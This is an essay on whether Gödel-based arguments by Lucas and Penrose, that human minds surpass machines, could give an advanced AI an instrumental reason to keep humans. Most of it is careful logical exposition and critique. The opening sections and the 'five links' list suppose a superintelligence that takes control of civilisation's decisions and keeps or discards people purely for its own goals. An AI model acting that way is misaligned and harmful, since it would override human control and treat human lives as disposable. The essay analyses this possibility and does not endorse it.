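# Could Claims of Non-Computable Human Insight Give an AI Reason to Keep Humans?

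## The hope and the ideas it rests on

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems, which concern what mathematicians can and cannot prove from a fixed set of axioms. Some philosophers and mathematicians have since concluded from them that a human mind can do what no computer can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended his own version in books published in 1989 and 1994, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Both argue against mechanism, the thesis that some computer program could do everything a human mind can do.

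An AI that runs on computers is a program, however capable, so if mechanism is false, it would lack whatever puts human minds beyond programs. The hope is that an advanced AI might then keep humans, even if it did not like them or wish them well, because they could see truths that it could not reach. Alexey Turchin, who writes on the risks of AI, has published a version of this idea.

The hope concerns only instrumental reasons for an AI to keep humans, meaning that keeping them would serve some further goal. British coal miners had an instrumental reason to take canaries underground, because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame the men. A miner who had grown fond of his bird also placed final value on it, meaning that he valued it for its own sake. Once electronic detectors arrived, fondness was the only reason left to keep the bird. An AI that placed final value on human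 lives would have a reason to keep people whether or not they could outdo a program at anything.

Writers on AI risk more often treat instrumental reasons as a source of danger. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, for example, argues that a superintelligence would probably have an instrumental motivation to take control of the key decisions about civilisation, even if it did not explicitly seek control. The hope rests on the same style of reasoning but has a happier conclusion.

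Ordinary mathematical talent will not give an AI reason to keep humans. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems are now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. They have solved dozens in a few months, some alone and some with human partners. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. If humans have something to offer such a system, it must be an ability that no improvement in programs could match, and explaining what that would mean requires some logic.

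### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a machine can check whether a string of symbols is a correct proof. A machine can also list the system's theorems by going through every finite string of symbols in order of length and printing the last line of each one that is a correct proof. The standard formal system for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, has a few axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. A much stronger system, the set theory ZFC, is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

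What follows depends on two properties of formal systems, consistency and soundness. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. This is the minimum requirement, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything. A system is sound if every statement it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can avoid contradiction and still prove false statements.

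The standard model of a computer program is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with two states can print alternating 0s and 1s for ever. A single "universal" machine, with a longer table, can imitate every other Turing machine.

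Turing gave his machines an endless tape and set no limit on their running time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that he did this so that no task would count as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. Some computable tasks would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Because the definition is so permissive, a task that no Turing machine can do is also beyond any computer built on the same principles. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that some Turing machine can solve any problem a person could solve by following a definite method.

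A task is non-computable if no Turing machine can do it, however long it runs. This is much stricter than being very hard, because faster chips or better training make no difference. The term applies only to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, a trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows whether it is the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no".

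### The halting problem

The best-known non-computable task is the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Turing proved closely related tasks impossible in 1936, and the problem got its modern form and name in the 1950s.

Suppose someone had written a program H that solves the problem. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always correctly outputs either "halts" or "never halts". We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program p as its input. D uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "never halts", D halts.

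Next, D runs on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever, and if H reports that D never halts, D halts, so H is wrong either way. The same construction works against any candidate for H, so no such program can exist.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but waiting can't show that a program runs forever, because even after a billion steps it might stop at the next one. People and programs can still prove that many particular programs run forever. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

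In 1938 Turing introduced an imagined way around the obstacle, an "oracle" that, in the words of the article *Alan Turing*, performs an uncomputable operation "as if by magic". Arbital's *Turing machine* describes a robot that writes a problem on the whiteboards of one hall and finds a correct solution on the whiteboards of the hall next door. What the robot gains depends on which problems the second hall can solve. Solutions to multiplication problems would only save it time. A halting oracle, which correctly answers every question about whether a program will halt, would let it solve problems that no Turing machine can. The most ambitious form of the hope is that humans could serve as an oracle for an AI.

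### One conjecture, one program

Many mathematical questions can be restated as questions about whether a program ever halts. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in a letter to Leonhard Euler, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 11 + 17. A program could check the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and halt if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if this program never halts.

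1. Start with N = 4.
2. Go through all the ways of writing N as a sum of two whole numbers, and check whether both are prime.
3. If no pair passes, stop. If one does, add 2 to N and go back to step 2.

Each round takes a finite time, and the program stops only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. So Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly if the program never halts. *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2* (Proof Engine, 2026) records that Tomás Oliveira e Silva had checked every case up to 4 × 10^18 by 2013, so the program would run at least that far. Whether it would run for ever is still unknown. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint of 4 December, treats the conjecture as unproved. Someone with a halting oracle could settle it by asking whether the program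 halts.

Logicians call a claim of this form a Π1 (read "pi-one") statement. It asserts that every whole number passes some mechanical test. This is equivalent to saying that a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first failure, never halts. Conversely, any claim that a program never halts is a Π1 statement, because it asserts that the program is still running after n steps for every whole number n, and a machine can check this for each n. The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a Π1 statement.

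A long enough search will find a counterexample to any false Π1 statement, so only true ones can stay out of reach. Programs can make progress on those too, case by case. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best earlier result covered only sufficiently large numbers and assumed an unproved hypothesis, and the new proof has been checked in the proof-checking language Lean 4. GPT-6 Astra, itself a program, thereby established that a program searching for a counterexample would never halt. Turing's theorem allows any number of such proofs.

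### Gödel's two theorems

A form of incompleteness follows from the halting problem. Suppose some sound formal system could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. To decide whether a program p halts, one could run p on one computer while a second listed the system's theorems. Either p would halt, or the theorem "p never halts" would appear on the list. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for every sound formal system, there is a program that never halts, but the system cannot prove that it never halts.

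Gödel's first theorem, which came five years before Turing's paper, is more specific and assumes less. For any consistent formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor refute. This version includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. Given a description of F, a machine can also use Gödel's method to write down a particular sentence that F cannot prove, called the Gödel sentence G(F).

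Gödel's recipe begins by giving every formula of F, and every proof in F, a different whole number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Because checking a proof is mechanical, the language of arithmetic can express "the number x codes an F-proof of the sentence with number y" as a relation between numbers, just as it expresses "x is divisible by y".

The next step makes a sentence refer, in effect, to itself. Take a formula with a gap in it, marked by the variable x, and fill the gap with the formula's own code number. If the formula had number n, call the number of the resulting sentence d(n). Computing d is again mechanical, so arithmetic can express it too. Now consider this formula:

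*No number codes an F-proof of the sentence with number d(x).*

It has a code number like any other formula, say m. Filling its gap with m gives G(F):

*No number codes an F-proof of the sentence with number d(m).*

But d(m) is the number of the sentence one gets by putting m into formula m, and that sentence is G(F). So G(F) is true if and only if F does not prove it. People often paraphrase G(F) as "I am not provable in F". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with this paraphrase, because the construction guarantees only that G(F) and the claim that F does not prove it are both true or both false, not that they mean the same thing.

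Suppose F proved G(F). Some number would code the proof, and F contains enough arithmetic to verify this. F would then also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). No number then codes a proof of G(F), which is what G(F) asserts, so G(F) is true. G(F) is also a Π1 statement, so whether it is true is a halting question. The matching program searches through the proofs of F and stops if it finds one of G(F).

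None of this shows that some truths are unprovable in every formal system. Adding G(F) to F as an axiom makes it provable in one line. But the enlarged system is also a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence, and adding more axioms in this way never makes it complete.

Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes an F-proof of 0 = 1, which is true exactly when F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent F with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove Con(F). The argument of the last few paragraphs is elementary enough to carry out inside such an F, so F proves "if Con(F), then G(F)". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F), which a consistent F does not. The theorem does not rule out establishing F's consistency in other ways, and for many systems mathematicians have convincing ones.

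Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If F is consistent, adding the negation of Con(F) as an axiom produces such a system. The new system is consistent because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(F) in F, which the theorem rules out. It is not sound because the added axiom is false.

F can therefore prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but it cannot prove that F is consistent. A mathematician working outside F who trusts it will conclude that G(F) is true. In 1939, Turing wrote of formulae "seen intuitively to be correct" that cannot be proved in the system at hand. Lucas and Penrose, in different ways, take such insight as evidence of an ability that no program has.

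### The five links

Even if they are right, it does not follow that an AI would keep anyone. The hope needs a chain of five claims.

1. Humans can do something non-computable. The claim is about which questions people can answer correctly, and it is separate from whether computers can be conscious or what brains are made of. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to machine consciousness by level, and they put appeals to non-computable abilities at the level of inputs and outputs, apart from objections about a system's inner organisation or its physical material. A program that felt nothing but gave all the answers humans give would have no need of humans as a source of answers.

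2. The ability yields answers the AI can use. An insight that never went beyond the truth of Gödel sentences might be of no practical interest, and one that came mixed with undetectable errors might be worse than none.

3. The AI cannot get those answers without living people. The canary lost its job to a detector. If human insight depends on some physical process in the brain, an AI might build that process without building, or keeping, a person.

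4. The AI can recognise the ability, or at least gives it enough credence, meaning a high enough probability. An AI acts on what it believes, so a real ability that it dismissed would protect nobody. The reverse also holds, and it makes the chain a little less fragile than it looks: an AI that wrongly suspected humans of such an ability might keep them all the same.

5. The benefit outweighs the cost of keeping humans, and the keeping is of a kind that humans would want. The second half is easy to forget. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that keeps people alive for the sake of some unrelated goal, and sees no real chance that it would also keep them "healthy and happy and free". An AI that cared about human welfare as such would be another matter, but that is final value, and the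 hope was supposed to do without it.

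## Lucas's argument that no machine can match a mind

Lucas read *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, his paper against mechanism, to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. It is the starting point for most later claims that Gödel's theorems show human minds can do what computers cannot. Lucas (1961) argues as follows.

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many starting assumptions and finitely many types of operation. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system F.
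2. People can do simple arithmetic, so a machine that models a mind must be able to do it too. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to F.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. Lucas can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so he is not that machine.

Since the reasoning does not depend on which machine it is, Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

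The link between machines and formal systems has caused little controversy. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, accepts it for everything equivalent to a Turing machine and sees no sign that neural networks or machine learning go beyond that class. Nearly all the dispute is about how Lucas knows that G(F) is true.

### Why the mechanist has to move first

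An obvious reply is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas agrees that anyone can do this, but the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, so he can repeat the argument. In 1950 Turing had already called such a success a "petty triumph" over one machine, because some other machine could have done as well. Lucas answers that he does not need to beat all machines at once. If mechanism is true, some machine matches the mind, so he only needs to show that each candidate fails to match it. Similarly, every whole number has a greater one, although no whole number is greater than all the others.

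He therefore sets the argument up as a game. The mechanist names a definite machine, and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. The mechanist may then change the machine, and Lucas may look again. The mechanist has to go first because Gödel's recipe needs a specific program F before it can produce a G(F) for Lucas to assert. By naming a machine, the mechanist also commits to the claim that it is a believable model of a mind. Lucas relied on this commitment more and more in his later defences.

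Lucas admits that the question on which each machine fails is a niggling one. But he wants to show only that minds and machines differ, and a trivial difference is enough for that.

### How Lucas knows that the machine is consistent

Suppose the mechanist names a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA). Lucas can respond with Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent. Krajewski (1988) notes in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?* that this works just as well as the Gödel sentence. Lucas is right when he asserts that PA is consistent, and the program will never list Con(PA).

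Lucas presumably accepts Con(PA) for the usual reason. The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so PA never proves the false statement 0 = 1. But this reasoning can be written as a short proof in the set theory ZFC, where one can define the set of whole numbers, define truth for sentences about them, and check that the axioms of PA are true of them. A program that lists the theorems of ZFC will therefore print Con(PA), so the sentence Lucas used to beat one program is one that another program also produces.

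If the mechanist now names the ZFC program, Lucas has to assert that ZFC is consistent. Other programs can prove this too, from stronger axioms about very large sets. Fewer people are sure of those axioms than of counting, so Lucas has weaker grounds for his assertion each time the mechanist names a stronger program.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the general objection with Lucas in a Princeton bar before Lucas's 1961 paper came out, and published it in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G(F)", which F itself proves. To outdo F, Lucas must add that F is consistent, which Gödel's reasoning does not establish. Rucker (2020) still ranks this as the best counterargument.

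In a discussion at MIT in 1967, Putnam identified the error more exactly as Lucas's move from "I can see that, if F is consistent, G(F) is true" to "if F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true". Someone outside a locked room can see that if there is a cat in the room, there is an animal in it. It does not follow that if there is a cat in the room, they can see that there is an animal in it.

Very good logicians have mistaken inconsistent systems for consistent ones. Gottlob Frege's system of logic looked sound until June 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction in it. Anyone who had known Gödel's method and applied it to Frege's system a month earlier would have asserted a falsehood, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is false if it can be proved. The logician Martin Davis, whom Lucas quotes, names Curry,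 Church, Quine and Rosser as others who proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

Conversely, a system can be consistent when nobody can vouch for it. W. V. Quine published a set theory called New Foundations in 1937, and Krajewski wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew whether it was consistent. Randall Holmes had by then spent years on a proof that it is, and in 2024 Sky Wilshaw finished checking a version of that proof in Lean. For more than eighty years, standing outside the system had not helped anyone establish its consistency, and a proof that a program can check finally settled the matter.

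Lucas has two replies to Putnam. One, in *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003), a talk from 1996, appeals to consistency proofs from outside a system, such as Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof for PA, which uses a principle that PA cannot prove. But ZFC can prove that principle, so Gentzen's proof does not show that Lucas can prove anything the ZFC program cannot.

His favourite reply uses the game. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), a retrospect from 1990 that reuses his old title, he takes the machine's consistency "on the word of the mechanist". An inconsistent machine would assert anything, so nobody could seriously offer it as a model of a mind. In *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), which first appeared in 1968, he turns this into a trick question by asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and ruled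 out as a model of a mind. If the answer is no, there is at least one sentence the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and Lucas can assert it.

The logician Hao Wang objected that this asks too much of the mechanist, because no program can sort consistent machines from inconsistent ones. Lucas retorts that a mechanist who cannot answer has not done his homework. But mechanism could be true even if no mechanist ever found the answer. And if Lucas may use the mechanist's word that F is consistent as a premise, the machine should get it as an input, from which it can immediately derive G(F). Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine. But by that standard, the extra premise also makes Lucas different from the person the mechanist set out to model.

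*Satan stultified* also contains a version of the argument without an opponent. Lucas supposes that he is the machine with system T and reasons that, since he is consistent, T is consistent, so G(T) is true. T cannot prove G(T), yet he has just established it, so he concludes that he is not T. But he has reached G(T) only on the supposition that he is T, and a program with system T could draw the same conclusion from the same supposition. The program cannot assert G(T) outright, but Lucas has not done that either. His reasoning shows only that he is not a consistent program that can prove its own consistency, which is a much narrower result than the falsity of mechanism.

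### Being a machine without knowing which

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out in detail what this leaves open. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, takes everything that he himself can prove, on the understanding that it is all true, and compares it with the output of a program W. He derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

- He can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
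- He can prove that whatever W proves is among the things he can prove, or follows from them by logic.
- W does in fact prove everything he can prove.

Only the last of these three claims is mechanism, and Lucas rejects it while keeping the other two. Gödel's theorems require only that at least one of the three be given up, so a mechanist can instead conclude that Benacerraf cannot prove one of the other two. Benacerraf may be a Turing machine whose program is too complicated for him to discover. He says that such a machine could not obey the old instruction to "know thyself".

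Having the program's text might not help, since, as Krajewski remarks, engineers routinely have the complete text of a large program without being certain what it will do. He imagines a civilisation of robots on the Moon that, after evolving for many generations, produces Luke, a robot with exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Lucas could not establish that Luke was consistent, so he could not properly assert Luke's Gödel sentence. Luke would be in the same position regarding Lucas, and would probably be just as convinced that he was the better one.

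Lucas found this evasive, because he thought a mechanist who told him he was a machine, but not which one, had said nothing. That seems too harsh, since "one of these keys opens the door" is a definite claim, and there can be good evidence for it before anyone has tried the keys. Evidence that a computer could simulate everything in the brain would similarly support mechanism without identifying a program.

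Lucas also accuses Benacerraf's mechanist of omega-inconsistency, which means asserting that some number has a property while being able to show that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Lucas argues that the mechanist claims some program is Lucas, even though Lucas can show for each program that it is not him. But he can show this only for programs that he can prove consistent or catch in a contradiction. If he is a consistent program, he can do neither for his own, so the accusation assumes that he is not such a program, which is what he is trying to prove.

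Lucas's last reply, in the 1996 talk, is that he does not have to work alone. At the original reading in 1959, Michael Dummett had suggested that other mathematicians would gladly help a human defeat a machine, and by 1996 Lucas could add computers to the team. A team would make it easier to write down the Gödel sentence of an enormous program, but that step is mechanical, and the difficulty is in knowing that the program is consistent.

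### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had rejected the argument from Gödel's theorem before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine could be if it is allowed to make mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes too, and in 1950 he saw no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

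Putnam had made a similar suggestion to Lucas, that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies. When somebody points out that we have contradicted ourselves, we withdraw one of the two statements, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. He also considers a machine that has a contradiction in its axioms and a rule for hiding it, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thinks this is no model of reason, because a reasonable person does not accept a form of argument one time and reject it the next merely to avoid the conclusion. In his 1990 retrospect, Lucas adds that a mechanist who declares all minds inconsistent has undermined his own arguments.

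Some of this is persuasive. Krajewski, who rejects Lucas's argument, also finds it implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent. But people do not draw every consequence of their beliefs, and mathematics carried on as usual when contradictions turned up in set theory over a century ago. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanist could also reply that we may reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

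Turing's point needs only a program that can assert things provisionally and take them back. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that would adopt unproved conjectures as axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answers that such a machine would still follow rules, and that Gödel's method would therefore work on it as on any other machine. In a footnote, he makes this conditional on a machine being able to list the sentences in question. That condition may fail for a program that can retract its assertions.

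A program can start by asserting, of every program p, that p never halts. It then runs them all in parallel, a few steps at a time, and withdraws its assertion about any that halts. It makes infinitely many mistakes but eventually corrects each one. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true statements of the form "p never halts", and these cover every true Gödel sentence. No program can list exactly these statements, because such a list would solve the halting problem. Gödel's theorem therefore does not apply to them, and Lucas cannot find a true Gödel sentence that the program withdraws.

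This program is useless for doing mathematics because it never indicates which of its assertions are final. Lucas could fairly say that it is nothing like a mind, but it is still a machine, and he cannot find a gap in it with his method. According to Krajewski, Putnam made the general point in 1995 that mathematicians change their minds about what they have proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not cover a program that can do the same.

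### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, a reply to Lucas under Lucas's own title, described the argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He showed how to perform it on Lucas, with this sentence:

*Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.*

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he is saying that he cannot consistently do what he is doing. If he were consistent in asserting it, the sentence would be false. So he cannot consistently assert it, and since that is what the sentence states, it is true. Anyone except Lucas can consistently say so. By the standard Lucas applies to machines, Whiteley can therefore do something that Lucas cannot, although a similar sentence with Whiteley's name in it would limit Whiteley in the same way.

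G(F) is a statement of arithmetic, but Whiteley's sentence relies on the loose English phrase "consistently assert", so Lucas's defenders can treat it as a word puzzle like "this statement is false". Douglas Hofstadter pressed Whiteley's objection in 1981, and Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him in 1990.

A stricter version of the sentence is harder to dismiss. In an appendix, Benacerraf takes the principle that whatever he can prove is true, and uses Gödel's technique to construct a sentence K equivalent to "I cannot prove K". If he could prove K, it would be true, and then he could not prove it. So he cannot prove K, and K is therefore true. But this reasoning is itself a proof of K, which is a contradiction. The contradiction arises because he counts the principle among the things he can prove. The argument doesn't assume that he is a machine, so the difficulty of proving one's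 own reliability is not limited to machines. It also casts doubt on Benacerraf's own reconstruction of Lucas's argument, which relies on the same principle, as he admits.

### A rule for answering every machine

Lucas says that he can take on all comers. Krajewski proves that nobody can do so by a fixed procedure without falling into contradiction. Number all the programs that print arithmetical sentences M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and suppose that Lucas has a rule that answers the machine Mₙ with a sentence r(n). Krajewski assumes three things about the rule:

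- A program could carry it out.
- It gives an answer whenever Mₙ is consistent, and perhaps in other cases too.
- When Mₙ is consistent, r(n) is a sentence that Mₙ never prints.

He does not require the answers to be Gödel sentences, or even to be true. Even so, the answers taken together are inconsistent. Since a program could carry out the rule, some program prints all the answers and nothing else. This program is M_k for some number k on the list. If the answers were consistent, M_k would be a consistent machine, and the rule would have to produce a sentence r(k) that M_k never prints. But r(k) is one of the answers, and M_k prints all of them.

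Lucas can go wrong sooner with Gödel sentences. If he answers even one inconsistent machine with its Gödel sentence, he has asserted a falsehood that basic arithmetic can refute.

Lucas might reject the assumption that a program could carry out his rule. In the 1990 retrospect he distinguishes Gödel's argument in its exact form, which a machine could carry out, from a style of arguing that an intelligent person learns and adapts as needed. Krajewski replies that if the style is not mechanical, Lucas has assumed what he set out to prove. Lucas might also decline to answer a machine unless somebody vouches for its consistency, but then whoever vouches for it needs the unusual ability.

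The theorem does not show that mechanism is true, as Krajewski says himself, or that Lucas actually believes a contradiction. It does help to identify the ability Lucas would need, which is knowing which systems are consistent. Writing down their Gödel sentences is routine, but anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent would be a halting oracle. To find out whether a program p runs for ever, take basic arithmetic and add "p never halts" as an axiom. If p does halt, basic arithmetic can prove it, because the run is finite and can be checked step by step, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If p never halts, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. An AI would have good reason to be interested in somebody who could always answer such questions, but Lucas has given no reason to think that anyone can.

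### Strengthening a system again and again

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, thought that the game depended on counting. In *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, Good (2003) observes that a second computer, programmed with Gödel's construction, could take the human player's place and keep playing for a long time.

Adding Con(F₀) as an axiom to a sound system F₀, such as PA, gives a new system F₁. Adding Con(F₁) to F₁ gives F₂, and so on. A single program can list the theorems of all these systems by working on the first system for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, then on the first three, and so on. The combined system is called F_ω, where ω (omega) is the first position after all the finite ones. F_ω cannot prove Con(F_ω), and adding that as an axiom gives F_ω+1. The positions continue through ω+2 and ω+3 to ω+ω, and far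 beyond. Mathematicians call all these positions, finite and infinite, ordinals. Every system in the sequence is sound, because each added axiom is true.

Lucas anticipated a machine with what he called a "Gödelizing operator", and he replied that a mind could take the operator into account and go one step further. Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any person ever could. Hofstadter drew on a theorem of Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene, that no program can name all the ordinals that programs can describe, and he expected any human player to run out of names eventually too. Lucas welcomes the theorem in his 1996 talk, saying that when the standard names run out, people invent new ones "not according to some rule but by the exercise of ingenuity". He is confident that they always can, but he offers no proof.

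A theorem Turing proved in 1939 shows what such ingenuity would have to achieve. A program cannot work with an infinite ordinal directly. It needs a notation, which for an ordinal such as ω is a program that lists the stages leading up to it. The same ordinal has infinitely many notations, and they can give systems of different strength. Turing proved that for every true Π1 statement, there is a notation for ω+1 whose system proves it. The ordinal ω+1 is one step past the first infinite stage, so if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some version of F_ω+1 proves it at that step.

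The way the notation works shows why this is not a way to settle every such question. A program E can list F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, but test one more even number against Goldbach's conjecture before it lists each stage. If a number ever fails, E instead lists S, the combined system that E itself describes, together with Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. (A program can refer to its own text, much as a Gödel sentence refers to itself.) The stage after S adds Con(S) as an axiom, and it proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines. If the conjecture were false, S would contain Con(S) and so, by Gödel's second theorem, would be inconsistent. But Con(S) is an axiom of this stage, so S is consistent and the conjecture is true.

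Nobody learns anything about even numbers from this proof, because trusting it requires already knowing that the conjecture is true. E is a notation for ω if the conjecture is true, but otherwise it is not a notation at all, and the system built on it is inconsistent. Krajewski makes the general point that the progression eventually decides all Π1 statements, but that the outcome depends on how one presents the ordinals.

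Lucas would therefore need a reliable way to tell good notations from bad ones, for ordinals of every size that programs can describe. Even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough to do this. Turing left the task to intuition and, Lucas reports, wanted to strain intuition as little as possible. Lucas concedes that Turing did not conclude from this that minds surpass machines. Where logicians have found good notations, as for the ordinal that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, they have also proved that the notations are good, and a program can check those proofs.

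## Penrose's arguments from the soundness of mathematicians

Lucas never explained how he could know that an arbitrary machine is consistent. Penrose tries to derive that knowledge from mathematicians' confidence in their own methods. If they prove only truths, and know that they do, then a program that captured their methods would also prove only truths, and they would know that too. He built two arguments on this idea in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The first is similar to Lucas's but tidier. The second was new, and logicians were still arguing about what is wrong with it more than twenty years later.

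The simpler argument was enough to convince Penrose himself. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalls sitting in on a logic course as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952/53. Until then he had been close to thinking that the mind is a computer, but Gödel's theorem persuaded him otherwise because he took it to show how to go beyond any system of rules that one can trust.

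### A procedure that examines its own run

The simpler argument uses programs rather than axioms. The programs that take a whole number as input can be numbered, and C_q(n) stands for program number q running on the number n. Suppose that mathematicians use some procedure A to establish that computations never halt. A takes two numbers, q and n, and if A halts, this counts as a verdict that C_q(n) never halts. A is sound, meaning that its verdicts are always right, but it need not reach a verdict in every case.

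1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call its number k. A(n, n) and C_k(n) are then the same computation for every n.
2. Let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k), so A is now examining its own run.
3. If this computation halted, that would be a verdict that C_k(k) never halts. The verdict would be wrong, because C_k(k) would just have halted.
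4. A is sound, so the computation never halts. C_k(k) therefore runs for ever, and A never reaches a verdict on it.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the leading logician Feferman (1995) finds nothing wrong with this theorem, which is close to one that Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow the four steps and conclude that C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish this, so it does not contain all of that person's methods. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using "a knowably sound algorithm", meaning one that they could know to be sound.

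None of the nine critics disputed this conclusion, as Penrose pointed out. But a mechanist can accept it and still reply that mathematicians might be using an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, or one that is always right although they cannot know that it is. Penrose spends much of the book trying to rule out both possibilities.

### Errors and unknown algorithms

Mathematicians make mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott cited a proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for eleven years before anyone refuted it. Penrose replies that such mistakes can be corrected. His argument concerns what mathematical understanding can establish in principle, and he thinks that if this ideal were unsound, science would collapse along with mathematics.

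Penrose admits that real mathematicians might conceivably be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not. But he asks how mere programs could strive for a non-computable ideal and come close to it. The self-correcting program in the last section already does something like this, since it ends up right about every program although no program could list its final answers. A mind that corrects itself could be a much better program of the same general kind.

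Penrose also argues that we need to consider only finitely many assertions, and that it would take a "conspiracy" to stop every program from removing the errors from a finite list. A suitable program does exist, since it could just contain the corrected list. But his conclusion about knowably sound algorithms applies only if somebody knows which program that is and knows that it has missed no errors. Knowing that the list is finite isn't enough to know either of these things.

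Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants that we are sound and suggests that some sound system F captures our reasoning, although we cannot tell that F is sound. F might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody has shown that people can assess the soundness of a system like that. He thinks that relying on human error instead would concede too much, because it would suggest that no sound program could match our arithmetical abilities and that we can see the truth of Gödel sentences only because we are unsound.

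Penrose answers that F consists of axioms and rules. We could see that the axioms are true, since F accepts them and F has only our abilities. We could also see that the rules are valid, since it is hard to believe that our mathematics depends on rules we would find "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers replies that this assumes F resembles the formal systems in a logic textbook. A simulation of a whole brain would take in a statement and output "yes" or "no". One can convert such a program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program and no easier to assess.

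Identifying F by studying the brain would not help either. Chalmers points out that this would give us information from outside F, and a contradiction arises only if F can establish its own consistency without outside information.

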